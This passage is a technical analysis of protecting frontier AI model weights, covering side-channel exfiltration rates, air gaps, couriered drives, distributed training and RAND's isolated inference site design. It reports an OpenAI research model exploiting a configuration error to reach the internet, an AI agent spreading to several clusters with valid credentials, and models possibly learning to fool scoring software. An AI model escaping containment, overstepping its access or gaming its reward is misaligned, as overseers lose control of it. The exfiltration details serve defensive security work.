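Malware can also send data without a drive, by making hardware give off signals. For example, it can vary how hard a processor works, which changes how much power the machine draws. Someone measuring the power line elsewhere can read those changes as ones and zeros.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects measured rates for several such channels. MIRI, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, was studying how inspectors could stop a data centre's owner from communicating secretly. It therefore considered both malware and transmitters that the owner might hide in the servers. An outside attacker would have to smuggle these transmitters in.

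| Channel | What the attacker needs inside | Measured rate | Time to leak 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power line | malware | 1,000 bit/s | 507 years |
| Radio from memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | malware | 100,000 bit/s | 5 years |
| Ultrasound over 6 metres of air | a hidden transmitter | 180,000 bit/s | 2.8 years |
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | a hidden transmitter | 17.4 Mbit/s | 11 days |

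The times in the last column come from dividing the 16 trillion bits in 2 TB by each rate. At the power line's 1,000 bits per second, the transfer would take about 507 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about a quarter of a second. Heat would be even slower, because temperatures change too gradually to carry much data.

Most of these experiments used a receiver very close to the transmitter, and a hall full of busy machines would be noisier than a laboratory. But a thief could round the weights to 4 bits, which would cut every time in the table to a quarter. Even so, leaking a whole model by software alone looks impractical at a guarded site. A hidden transmitter is more dangerous because it could be fast enough to make the theft practical, and inspecting the hardware addresses that risk.

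Shielding is meant to stop both deliberate signals and accidental ones, since ordinary equipment can radiate traces of the data it is processing. The US government's work on the problem is known by the codename TEMPEST. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result in information theory, gives the maximum rate of any such channel:

maximum rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Suppose malware can use 1 GHz of bandwidth (the range of frequencies available to the attacker), and its signal outside the room would be 1,000 times as strong as the noise without shielding. The maximum data rate is then about 10 Gbit/s, far more than anyone has achieved in practice. According to MIRI, tests suggest that some enclosures built to an NSA specification weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten billion times. This would reduce the maximum to about 144 bits per second. At that rate,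 sending 2 TB would take about 3,500 years, but sending a key would still take less than two seconds.

Shielding good enough for the weights may therefore not be good enough for the keys, which is another reason to keep the keys inside the encryptors and replace them often. MIRI aimed to limit leaks to a few thousand bits per second rather than prevent them entirely. It estimated that the materials would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price.

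Power lines are harder to protect than walls, because a filter that blocks every signal would also block the electricity. Commercial filters typically let through some frequencies in the kilohertz range, and MIRI proposes masking signals at those frequencies with artificial noise.

ESET found no confirmed case of malware using any of these channels in a real attack. But states have used planted radio transmitters. In 1984, the United States discovered that Soviet agents had fitted typewriters at its Moscow embassy with bugs that transmitted what the staff typed. Drives are the first priority, but a site built to withstand an OC5 attacker also needs the shielding.

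### OpenAI's 2026 incident and isolation by configuration

In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to block it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the model had exploited a configuration error and that OpenAI's monitors detected this. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

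OpenAI now trains its frontier models with a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The company has its own models try to break out, and these tests have found weaknesses. It considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

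The machines in OpenAI's environment had a physical path to the internet, which software settings were supposed to block. This kind of isolation lasts only while every relevant setting is right, and a capable model can keep searching for one that is wrong. With a real air gap, a wrong setting would not have been enough unless someone had also connected a cable or carried a drive.

Removing internet access does not make a multi-site network air-gapped, because the fibre between the sites still carries data automatically. Malware at one site could spread to another over that fibre.

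Monitoring is also a poor substitute for a physical limit on such a link. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to halt the job, according to EconoTimes. In that time, a 1.6 Tbit/s link can carry 7 TB, or three and a half copies of the model. A 16 Gbit/s link would carry 70 GB, or 3.5% of one copy, so a quick response is much more useful on a slower link.

Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* describes another recent intrusion, in which an AI agent went from running code in one small environment to controlling several computing clusters in under 13 hours. It mostly used valid credentials rather than software flaws. It got out through a server that fetched software packages from the internet for the machines inside. Many supposedly isolated systems have a server like this because they still need new software.

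### Updates, patches and training data

Even a truly air-gapped site needs new software, which staff have to bring in. Each delivery of security patches, code libraries or training data could also bring in malware, and some of these files come from public sources and nobody in the company has fully examined them. According to Sonatype, the usual checks at a classified network's boundary look for known malware and confirm a file's type and origin, but do not identify the components inside a piece of software. Sonatype sells tools that do this, so it has an interest in stressing the weakness. Still, the altered software that Juniper sent to its customers would have passed a check of its origin, because it did come from Juniper.

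Less frequent transfers leave known flaws unpatched for longer. Sonatype estimates that a fix takes days to arrive with weekly transfers, but perhaps three months if operators treat transfers as exceptional. The delay is less dangerous than on a connected network, because an attacker first has to get code across the gap to exploit the flaw. A company could reasonably load all the software and training data before a run, check everything thoroughly, and then allow only urgent fixes. But hardware would still fail during the run, and replacement parts can also contain malicious code.

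More sites mean more crossings. If each delivery independently has a probability q of bringing in malware that the checks miss, then over n deliveries:

probability of at least one infection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q were 0.1%, an invented value, one site with a weekly delivery would have a 5.1% chance of infection over a year. With two sites, each receiving its own weekly delivery, the chance that at least one became infected would be 9.9%. The company could instead check every delivery at a single entry point and send identical copies to both sites. This would keep the chance near 5.1%, but any malware that got through would reach both sites.

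Exchanging updates on disks adds many more crossings. If two sites each sent the other an update every day, a 100-day run would involve 200 deliveries. These disks come from inside the company, so they are less likely to introduce new malware than to spread an existing infection, as the Pentagon's thumb drives did. They are also easier to check than software, because the receiving site can reject any update with the wrong size or layout and never needs to run a program from the disk.

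## Carrying weights and updates on physical media

The draft SL5 standard requires physical media for any transfer too large for a weight enclave's outbound cap. Organisations already move models and training data this way, but the known shipments were occasional deliveries, not exchanges repeated throughout a training run.

### Model weights delivered to Los Alamos

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no internet connection. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, but its announcement does not describe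 the delivery.

Neither account specifies the data volume, encryption or travel time. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model as large as the one in the example run would fit on a single portable drive. The guards were presumably there because the weights were valuable rather than bulky.

Scientists at two other weapons laboratories also use the model, including Lawrence Livermore in California, about 1,400 km away. Their questions and the model's answers presumably travel over encrypted government links, while the weights stay at Los Alamos. The draft standard divides traffic similarly, with text on the network and weights carried by hand. Los Alamos is therefore a good precedent for delivering a finished model, but a training run would need repeated deliveries in both directions.

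### Training data flown to Malaysia

Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video. The company had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia with advanced Nvidia chips, which US export rules made hard to get in China. The engineers later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the trained model's parameters.

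Malaysia's government was still checking the story a week after it appeared, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Some retellings overstated the amount of data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reported 80 TB on each of the 60 drives, for a total of 4.8 petabytes, but hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 TB. A total of 80 TB across all 60 drives, or about 1.3 TB each, is plausible.

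The company flew the data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. It must have had a slow connection, since 80 TB takes 74 days at 100 Mbit/s but only 18 hours at 10 Gbit/s. If the journey took a day door to door, the suitcases carried data at an average of 7.4 Gbit/s.

The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard to make after they left. A company that supplies an enclave by courier would have a similar problem. Huang and Lin do not mention encryption, and the only precaution they describe is splitting the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. The return trip also shows how easily a trained model can be carried. Guards have to stop a stolen drive before it leaves the building, because afterwards it is hard to distinguish from ordinary luggage.

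### Transfer appliances

Cloud providers offer this kind of shipment as a routine service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sends customers a rugged storage device called Snowball Edge, which holds up to 210 TB. The customer fills it and returns it by UPS, normally with two-day shipping. A full device that arrives in two days moves data at an average of 9.7 Gbit/s. But AWS can take up to four weeks to prepare a device, and including that wait lowers the average to about 0.65 Gbit/s.

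The device encrypts everything with 256-bit keys and does not keep the keys after it loses power. It has a tamper-resistant case and a security chip that detects changes to the device's hardware or software. AWS inspects every device for tampering, then erases it to a NIST standard, and never sends the same one back to the customer. AWS also advises customers to keep their own copy of the data until the transfer has reached AWS. These are sensible precautions for a parcel that travels without a guard, and most would also suit a training site.

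But an AI company would probably have to set up its own courier system, because the market is moving away from such devices. AWS closed Snowball Edge to new customers in November 2025, and it recommends copying over the network for transfers between its own regions. It now directs new customers to network transfers or to Data Transfer Terminals, rooms where people plug in their own drives and upload the contents. AWS (2026) announced six more terminals in February, for a total of ten. Staff escort visitors to an unmarked room, and AWS initially charged $300 to $500 an hour, according to ITPro's *AWS opens physical sites for fast data uploads*. The terminals are no use for an isolated enclave, because they upload data straight to AWS's network.

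### A careful transfer, step by step

Thiergart and colleagues call for "encrypted physical media with appropriate physical safeguards" but do not spell out the safeguards. Their draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and they expect companies to take many other controls from existing government baselines. They do require two people to authorise sensitive operations, and suggest enforcing this by splitting cryptographic keys. A careful transfer from site A to site B could go like this:

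1. Two authorised people approve the transfer. For operations on weights, the draft requires at least one of them to have the company's highest clearance.
2. A separate machine inside site A's enclave checks the file. If it is an update, the machine subtracts the current weights from the last shared ones and confirms that the result matches exactly.
3. The enclave encrypts the file with a new 256-bit key and signs the encrypted version.
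4. The enclave splits the key into two shares. It sends one to site B by a separate route and keeps the other.
5. Staff copy the encrypted file to a new drive, seal the drive in a tamper-evident container, and record its serial number, weight and seal number.
6. Two couriers take the container directly to site B. They stay with it throughout and log every stop and handover.
7. Staff at site B compare the container and drive with the record and X-ray the drive. If everything matches, site A releases the second share of the key.
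8. A staging computer outside site B's enclave copies the whole drive once, verifies the signature on the copy, and passes the copy into the enclave through a data diode. The enclave then checks the signature again and decrypts the file.
9. Staff destroy the drive, and both sites erase the key.

Splitting the key takes only one XOR operation. The first share is a random number as long as the key, and the second is:

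second share = key XOR first share

If the key were 1011 and the random share 0110, the second share would be 1101. Site B combines 0110 and 1101 to recover 1011, but either share alone is a random number. Each share is only 256 bits, so site A could encrypt the second one and send it over the network. Even with a cap of 0.5 Mbit/s, sending it would take only about half a millisecond.

The staging computer never has the key, so an attacker who took it over with a malicious drive would get no readable data. The draft also calls for AI chips that accept data encrypted at its origin and decrypt it only inside the chip, which would hide an update from the ordinary servers in both enclaves.

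Destroying the drive is safer than erasing it, because erasure relies on the drive's own software, and solid-state drives have spare storage that overwriting can miss. Destruction also prevents malware like GoldenJackal's from using the drive to carry anything back.

### A stolen drive and a tapped link

Someone who steals the drive or taps a fibre gets only ciphertext, which they couldn't read if the company encrypted both with AES-256 and couriered the keys. The draft's rule about two encryptors from different manufacturers applies to links, not disks, but a flaw in one product could expose a disk just as easily. To guard against this, a company could have the enclave's software encrypt the file and then store it on a self-encrypting drive from an unrelated supplier.

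A tap on a link can collect every update for months without anyone noticing, whereas stealing a drive yields a single update and the couriers will probably notice. A careful spy would therefore copy the drive and put it back. Copying 2 TB takes about half an hour, so a drive left in a hotel room during dinner is at risk. The seals and the rule that two people stay with the drive are mainly meant to prevent secret copying.

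Carrying data on a drive also lets the company delay handing over the key. Both encryptors on a link must have the key while data is flowing, but with a drive, site A can keep one share of the key until the drive has arrived safely. If the drive disappears, site A destroys that share, and no insider at site B can help the thief decrypt the contents. If a spy secretly copies the drive and inspectors miss it, the spy can still steal the key until both sites erase it.

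If sites exchange updates only once a day, a fibre link could be as confidential as couriered disks. Two sites that each send 2 TB a day would exchange 400 TB in 100 days. A courier could deliver a one-time pad of that length in a single trip, on 14 disks of 30 TB. The sites could then send their encrypted updates over the fibre without waiting for couriers. The main reason to carry the updates themselves is therefore what an attacker could do with a live link from inside one of the sites.

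### Live connections, couriers and malicious drives

On a live link, malware in an enclave could send the weights out within seconds or minutes. With drives, every large transfer has to wait for people who can inspect or refuse it. A 100-day run with daily exchanges would involve 200 deliveries, few enough to investigate each one, whereas a synchronous run would make 864,000 exchanges. An attacker who wanted the drives would also have to recruit a courier or send people to the route, where police could catch them. An OC5 operation has the people to do this, but repeating it undetected for months would be much harder than recording the traffic on a fibre.

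This advantage would be greater with a strict air gap than under the draft, which leaves each enclave with a capped network connection. Malware could still receive commands over that connection, even if it could not send the weights out quickly.

Drives also pose risks because each one contains a small processor running its own firmware. In 2015, the security company Kaspersky described malware that could replace the firmware of hard drives from many well-known brands. A malicious drive could show the inspectors a clean file and then supply a different one when the enclave reads it. A USB device can also pose as a keyboard and type commands. Copying the drive once and checking only the copy defeats the file swap, and a staging computer that accepts only storage devices should defeat the fake keyboard.

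Magnetic tape avoids much of this problem because the electronics that read it are in a machine that never leaves the site. Vox's reporter saw shelves of tapes at Los Alamos that hold highly sensitive nuclear data. A common current type of tape stores 18 TB per cartridge, and writing 2 TB to it would take about 83 minutes.

The company would also have to trust more people. Sending two couriers on each of the 200 deliveries would mean 400 individual journeys in 100 days. If each courier made three a week, the company would need about ten. Splitting the key limits what a bribed or threatened courier can give away, and the signature prevents anyone from swapping in a forged update. But corrupt couriers could still delay a drive or let someone copy it.

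Some deliveries will fail even without sabotage. If each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 200 would be 87%. The training software must therefore be able to continue without an update. It must also prevent one site from applying an average that the other does not have, or the two copies of the model would diverge. Short messages confirming receipt would prevent this and are small enough to send over the capped network.

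### A daily exchange for pre-training

Sending 2 TB a day averages 185 Mbit/s, so capacity is no obstacle. The day between transfers is the difficulty, because the example run completes 8,640 steps in that time, far more than any synchronization interval in the DiLoCo experiments.

| Longest interval tested, in steps | Size of model | How many times longer a day would be |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 150 million parameters | 4.3 |
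| 300 | up to 2.4 billion | 29 |
| 100 | 4 billion, with two sites | 86 |
| 30 | 10 billion | 288 |

The comparison is less pessimistic if the interval is measured as a share of the whole run. The test with 2,000-step intervals lasted 64,000 steps, so its sites merged their models 32 times. Over 100 days, the example run would take 864,000 steps and merge 100 times. Each interval would be 1% of the run, compared with about 3% in the test. Nobody has shown which measure matters more. The damage probably depends on how far the two copies drift apart between merges, and the learning rate and the data affect that drift as well as the number of steps.

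Travel time is a further problem. Suppose that copying, checks and a 12-hour drive take 15 hours in total. If the chips trained for 24 hours and then waited 15 for the other site's update, they would compute only 62% of the time. If they kept training during the wait, each update would arrive 5,400 steps late. Streaming DiLoCo recommends a limit of five steps. A chartered plane might cut the delay to six hours, which is still 2,160 steps.

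A company can work out how much loss of quality would make the second site pointless. On the trend that Charles and colleagues measured, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.095. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.0475. Comparing one site with two that exchange updates at every step gives:

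loss with one site / loss with two sites = 2^0.0475 ≈ 1.033

The daily exchange is therefore worthwhile only if it raises loss by less than 3.3% compared with a closely linked run on both sites. If the chips wait 15 hours in every round, the two sites do 1.23 times the work of one site running nonstop, and that limit falls to 1.0%.

These margins are narrow, but a daily exchange might still work. In the 2023 tests on the smallest model, extending the interval from 50 to 1,000 steps raised loss by roughly 1%. A company could test an 8,640-step interval on a model of a few billion parameters before committing to a building plan. With 30 merges, the test would take about 260,000 steps, four times as many as in 2023. Until someone runs such a test, relying on a daily exchange for pre-training is risky.

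Couriers are more promising over short distances. If the sites were 20 km apart and staff wrote to several drives in parallel, a delivery might take an hour, or 360 steps. That is close to the 300-step interval tested on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. But hourly exchanges would mean 4,800 deliveries in 100 days, too many for the unhurried inspections that make couriers attractive. Two sites that close together may well share the same limited electricity supply, and getting more electricity is the main reason to have a second site.

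### Reinforcement learning with a daily exchange

Thiergart and colleagues offer reinforcement learning with daily gradient exchange as a speculative example of distributed training with physical media. Taken literally, this would be very slow. If the sites updated the weights only after exchanging gradients, they would make 100 updates in a 100-day run. The trainer in the earlier illustration produced new weights every 10 minutes, or 144 times a day.

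A better version would work like DiLoCo. Each site would spend the day generating answers, scoring them and updating its own copy of the model, and would then send the accumulated change. Each would learn from answers its own current model wrote, so neither would rely on stale answers from the other. The sites would exchange changes every 144 updates instead of every 8,640, because each update has to wait for the model to write thousands of long answers. Researchers have tested intervals in this range for pre-training, at least on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.

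The more usual arrangement, with training at one site and answers generated at the other, would not work with deliveries by road. The weights would take 15 hours to arrive and be used for up to 24 hours, and the answers would take another 15 hours to come back. By then the weights that produced them could be 54 hours old, or 324 versions out of date. In the *GAC* experiments, training collapsed when the weights were only 8 versions old. To keep the lag below 8 versions, the trainer could make no more than three updates a day. Each update could use about 480,000 answers instead of 10,000, but batches that large are unlikely to make up for so few updates.

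Running the full process at both sites therefore looks like the best use of couriers in training, although the evidence is indirect. In pre-training, both copies learn to predict similar text and tend to improve in similar ways. In reinforcement learning, each copy learns from its own attempts, so one might find a strategy that the other never tries, and averaging two good strategies could produce a bad one. The copies might also learn different ways to fool the scoring software.

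To guard against a bad merge, each site could test its own model, the other site's model and the average of the two on the same problems. Each site can reconstruct the other's model exactly, because it has the last shared weights and receives the other site's change. The sites could then agree over the capped network which model to keep. If they often rejected the average, the second site would be contributing little.

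A 100-day run would start with a delivery of about 6 TB to the second site, containing the weights and the optimiser's data. It would then need 200 deliveries, two a day, along with 200 drives to destroy, about ten couriers, and staff at both sites every day to inspect and load the drives. Each site would make 14,400 updates, and the sites would merge their results 100 times. The cost would be small compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The main risk for the company is that the merges might not help, and that it would only find this out after several weeks.

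### Which data to carry

Carriage suits some kinds of data much better than others, and the draft's rules are not always the reason to use it.

| Data | Amount in the example run | Is carriage practical? | Does security require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 TB per model | yes | it is the safer choice, whatever the draft requires |
| Checkpoints | up to 6 TB each | for backups, but not for quick recovery | same as for finished weights |
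| Synchronous updates | 2 TB every 10 seconds | no, since it would take 8,640 drives a day each way | only the draft's cap requires it |
| Daily updates | 2 TB a day each way | yes, but the effect on training is unproven | only the draft's cap requires it |
| Training data | terabytes to petabytes | yes, mostly before the run | for data from outside, but not between sites |
| Code | usually gigabytes or less | yes, with some delay | for code from outside, but not between sites |
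| Logs | gigabytes or more a day | only for full archives | no |

Finished weights are clearly better carried on physical media than sent over a network link. A company moves them rarely and can wait a day, and an attacker who decrypted a single network transfer would have the whole model. The same applies to checkpoints, except when a site has lost its copy and needs a replacement quickly. That site would miss 5,400 training steps during a 15-hour delivery, so it should keep spare copies in separate rooms.

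The case for using physical media is weaker for updates than for complete weights. If the encryption is sound and neither site is compromised, a link is as safe as a courier and far more useful. The draft requires physical media because its cap has to work even if the encryption fails or a site is compromised. A company could reject this reasoning for updates and still accept it for complete weights.

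Training data is bulky but easy to carry. A petabyte fits on 34 disks of 30 TB or on five of AWS's appliances. The draft's cap covers only data leaving an enclave, so it does not limit incoming training data. But the draft forbids any connection between the SL5 Network and outside networks, so data from outside has to be carried across. It then goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for content meant to corrupt the model and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best detectors cannot yet stop a sophisticated attacker, so they want companies to record which detector version screened each piece of data. Companies can then rescreen the data when detectors improve.

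Outside code needs the same kind of isolation and checking. The draft allows staff to send the code to an enclave over the network once they have tested and signed it. This is probably safer than carrying it on a drive, because the signature protects the code either way and the drive adds the risk of malicious firmware.

Logs are the one case where carrying data on physical media could make security worse. A network cap of 0.5 Mbit/s, at which the weights would take a year to leave, allows out about 5.5 GB a day, enough for error messages and progress charts. Taking complete logs out on a 2 TB drive would give malware enough space to copy the entire model. A company that needs complete logs could use write-once optical discs of 25 GB each. The weights would fill 80 discs, which a guard could count at the door.

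## RAND's design for a single-site inference data centre

Encryptors and couriers are meant to move model-sized data safely between sites. A company can avoid these transfers by keeping the weights in one building and letting only small messages in and out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes such a facility for inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries. RAND designed it for SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, and says companies could build it today with proven technology.

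Two years earlier, RAND (2024) had thought SL5 was out of reach. The newer claim covers an easier problem, because the model is finished, the software is fixed, and few people or connections reach the site. RAND concedes that these restrictions rule out general use and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### The data centre as a factory

In March 2026, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young presented the thinking behind such a site in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Engineers using it start from the losses they must prevent, such as theft of the weights, and work out what each part of the system must always or never do. Many security reviews instead start from a list of threats and add a control for each.

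Comer and Young listed the steps in the data centre's work, cut every step and feature they could do without, constrained what remained, and repeated the process. They came to see the data centre as a "factory". If it only turns queries into answers, it doesn't need remote logins or a software store, for example. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

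They made five main choices but gave few reasons for them. The benefits and costs in this table are therefore the likely ones.

| Choice | Likely benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent service that tolerates delay | operators can hold messages for checks, or shut the site down if something looks wrong | answers may come late |
| Fixed software, no networking | attackers have few ways in, and any changed program stands out | repairs to flawed software are slow |
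| Custom, special-purpose equipment | there are fewer features to attack, and engineers can check the whole system | development is expensive |
| Restricted physical inputs | fewer implants and malicious drives get in | spare parts and upgrades have to wait |
| Minimal staff on site | a spy has fewer insiders to recruit | broken machines stay broken for longer |

Some of RAND's recommended uses can tolerate delay better than others. An intelligence analyst can probably wait an hour for an answer, but a team responding to a flood may not be able to.

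### How a data diode works

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a laser at the sending end and a light sensor at the receiving end. The receiving end has no laser, so no software there can send anything back, even if it is misconfigured.

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) compares diodes with two other ways to make a connection one-way. One is a satellite or broadcast receiver with no circuitry for transmitting. The other is an ordinary network connection with outgoing traffic disabled, which is weaker because it stays one-way only while the software works correctly. OpenAI's model got online in September through a configuration error of this general kind.

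Most network software fails across a diode because it expects replies. TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, opens a connection with three messages:

1. The sender asks to connect.
2. The receiver agrees.
3. The sender confirms, and data starts to flow.

The diode blocks the receiver's agreement, so the sender retries a few times and then stops. The Diffie–Hellman key exchange fails for the same reason, since each side needs a number from the other.

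Engineers solve this by putting a relay computer on each side. The near relay completes the TCP connection itself, extracts the data and pushes it through the diode in packets that need no reply. The far relay collects the packets and opens a new connection to the destination. The two sides can encrypt the data with a key delivered by courier.

Neither relay can have a lost packet resent. Suppose a company sends the example run's 2 TB model through a diode in 222 million packets, and one packet in a million is lost at random. About 222 packets would never arrive. To protect against this, the sender can add one extra packet to every 100, equal to their XOR. If one packet in the group is lost, the receiver can rebuild it by applying XOR to the others. This adds 1% to the traffic and cuts the chance of an incomplete model to about 1.1%. Sending everything twice would cut it to about 0.02%.

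An inbound diode stops secrets from leaving by that path, but it doesn't stop malicious data from coming in. Srinivasan and Vasu list several possible attacks, including packets that crash the decoder, files that expand until they fill the memory, and poisoned weights disguised as an update. They propose checking a digital signature before any other software touches the data. An attacker would then need the signing key or a flaw in the signature check.

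They also prove that a remote attacker has no channel into the kind of terminal they propose, for which they have filed a patent application. But their definition of a remote attacker excludes anyone who can get a USB device plugged into the terminal, so the proof does not cover the most common known way across an air gap. GoldenJackal crossed air gaps this way, through unwitting embassy staff.

### A query's route through the site

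RAND's architecture combines separate partitions, data diodes and formally verified protocols for exchanges between "realms", which are presumably the partitions. A query could pass through a site built from these parts like this:

1. The user's computer encrypts and signs the query, gives it a number and sends it to a relay outside the site.
2. The relay pushes it through a diode into an intake partition, which checks the signature, decrypts the query and discards anything in the wrong format.
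3. The intake partition passes the text to the inference partition. This holds the weights and has no connection to the outside.
4. The model writes an answer, and the inference partition passes it to an output partition.
5. The output partition checks the format, encrypts the answer and sends it out through another diode, at a capped rate.
6. The user's computer matches the answer to the query by its number. If nothing arrives, it sends the query again.

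Two diodes pointing in opposite directions still form a loop. An attacker who controlled all three partitions could send commands in through one diode and receive stolen data through the other, much as over an ordinary cable. The design helps because the attacker has to compromise each partition in turn, and gets no response from the intake partition through the port used to attack it.

The exchanges between partitions are therefore critical. Military networks already pass data between areas of different sensitivity through guarded interfaces called cross-domain solutions. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, adapts these for cloud computing. RAND wants formal verification, or mathematical proof, for the parts that need the highest assurance.

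The proof's guarantees depend on the specification. For answers leaving the inference partition, the specification might require each message to contain a query number and up to 10,000 tokens, with each token a whole number below 200,000 (the size of the model's vocabulary). Engineers could then prove that the checking program accepts only such messages, never crashes and never sends one user's answer to another user.

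But a message can meet this specification and still contain stolen weights. Each token, chosen from 200,000 options, can encode about 17.6 bits, so malware in the inference partition could send the whole 2 TB model in roughly 900 billion valid tokens. Proving that messages have the right format cannot prevent this, so the site also needs the cap.

The cap barely restricts a small inference service. A cap of 0.5 Mbit/s, at which a theft would take a year, allows about 28,000 tokens a second at 18 bits per token. That is enough to serve about 560 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each. This would suit a government agency but not a public chatbot with millions of users, which may be one reason RAND recommends the design only for special purposes.

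### Loading the weights and freezing the software

The weights could enter through the inbound diode, since the cap applies only to outgoing data. At 10 Gbit/s, 2 TB would take about 27 minutes. But if new weights can arrive by the same path as queries, an attacker who gets the signing key can swap in a model with a hidden behaviour. Comer and Young's restricted physical inputs suggest a safer method: couriers deliver the weights, and staff load them through a separate port that otherwise stays locked.

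After staff load the weights, the site can record a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the weights changes. It can recompute the hash daily and shut down if the result differs. The same check works for programs, and engineers can store the most sensitive ones in memory that nobody can rewrite without replacing a chip.

Fixed software also makes it easier to deal with a weakness in current AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the chips cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations, such as reading memory and writing output, to leak data. One solution is to merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them can leak data. This takes a lot of work, but an inference site might have to do it only once for each model.

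The drawback is that known flaws stay in place until the next rebuild. The risk is smaller than on an ordinary network because attackers can reach little of the software. The programs that read incoming queries are the main exception, so they are the best candidates for formal verification.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a less restrictive approach called confidential computing for inference, in which the hardware also proves cryptographically which software is running. This would suit a large commercial service better, but the site would depend more on chips that, according to Thiergart and colleagues, do not yet meet SL5 requirements.

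### From proven parts to a proven facility

RAND's claim that companies can build the site today seems to be about the site's components. Organisations have used diodes, guarded interfaces and formally verified software for years. But RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that no complete facility existed in August 2026. If so, nobody had tested one against skilled attackers, and any cost estimate would have been rough.

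The combination matters because mistakes often occur where sound components meet, as they did in Juniper's software. A prototype would let a team with OC5-like skills look for such mistakes before the site holds valuable weights. Comer and Young offer no such test. The only figure they give for their method is "2 days vs 2 months", apparently the time executives needed to agree on a strategy.

o3's installation at Los Alamos shows that isolated inference is already practical. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory argue for isolated AI in defence, mainly because cloud providers can see their clients' queries. But keeping queries private is easier than protecting the weights from an OC5 attacker, so installations built for privacy are limited evidence for RAND's stronger claim.

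### What carries over to training

A single-site training run could use the same kind of boundary. Training data only needs to come in, so a diode suits it. Progress reports are small enough to fit under the outbound cap. In the example run, the 17 petabytes of updates that each site sends every day would stay inside the building, and nothing as large as the model would need to leave until the run ended. The cap, which rules out a training link between two sites, would hardly affect the work.

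The inside of the site is harder to copy. Training changes the weights at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The company could instead replay a random 1% of the steps on separate machines and check that the results match. If malware had altered k steps and could not tell which ones the site would replay:

probability of catching it = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

Malware that altered 300 steps would have a 95% chance of being caught, but malware that altered only 10 would have about a 10% chance. The method also requires calculations to give exactly the same result each time, which is difficult with thousands of chips working in parallel.

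Replaying training steps would not reveal poisoned data, because the replay would use the same data. Research described in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so an attacker doesn't need to control a large share of the data. This risk ends when training is complete, because a finished model at an inference site no longer learns from the data it receives.

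Training code also changes too often to freeze. Engineers fix bugs, try new data mixtures and adjust settings when a run becomes unstable. Some changes only alter a number, such as the learning rate, and a verified protocol could accept any value within a safe range. New code would need testing and signing every time, and a change to the core calculations could require verifying the chip programs again.

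Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is especially awkward because it runs programs that the model has just written, which nobody can test and sign in advance. The company could run them in a separate partition of the same building, which would receive the programs and return only scores. In the earlier illustration, the model's answers came to about 11 Mbit/s, so the link to this partition would have to be exempt from the 0.5 Mbit/s cap. The partition would then need its own strict limits on what could leave the building.

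A training site would also be difficult to run with minimal staff. An inference site can switch off a broken server and answer queries more slowly, but in synchronous training every hardware failure holds up all the chips, and failures are frequent. The draft SL5 standard requires at least two people with the highest clearance in the secured rooms and continuous escorts for visiting suppliers, so frequent repairs would take trusted staff a lot of time.

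### Putting the whole run in one place

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls purpose-built, fortress-like data centres the most straightforward way to protect a model's most sensitive details. The main obstacle for a frontier training run is electricity, because a single very large site concentrates demand in one place. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says adding data centres will require faster growth in energy generation and reform of the permit system.

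A company that already has two equal sites could train at one of them for longer. If the example run takes 100 days on both, it would take about 200 days on one. Expanding one site to hold all the chips would be quicker only if construction took less than 100 days, which is unlikely if the site needs a new power supply. The extra 100 days of training could still be very costly in a competitive market. The company could instead finish in 100 days at one site by using half the computation, but the model's loss would be about 3.3% higher.

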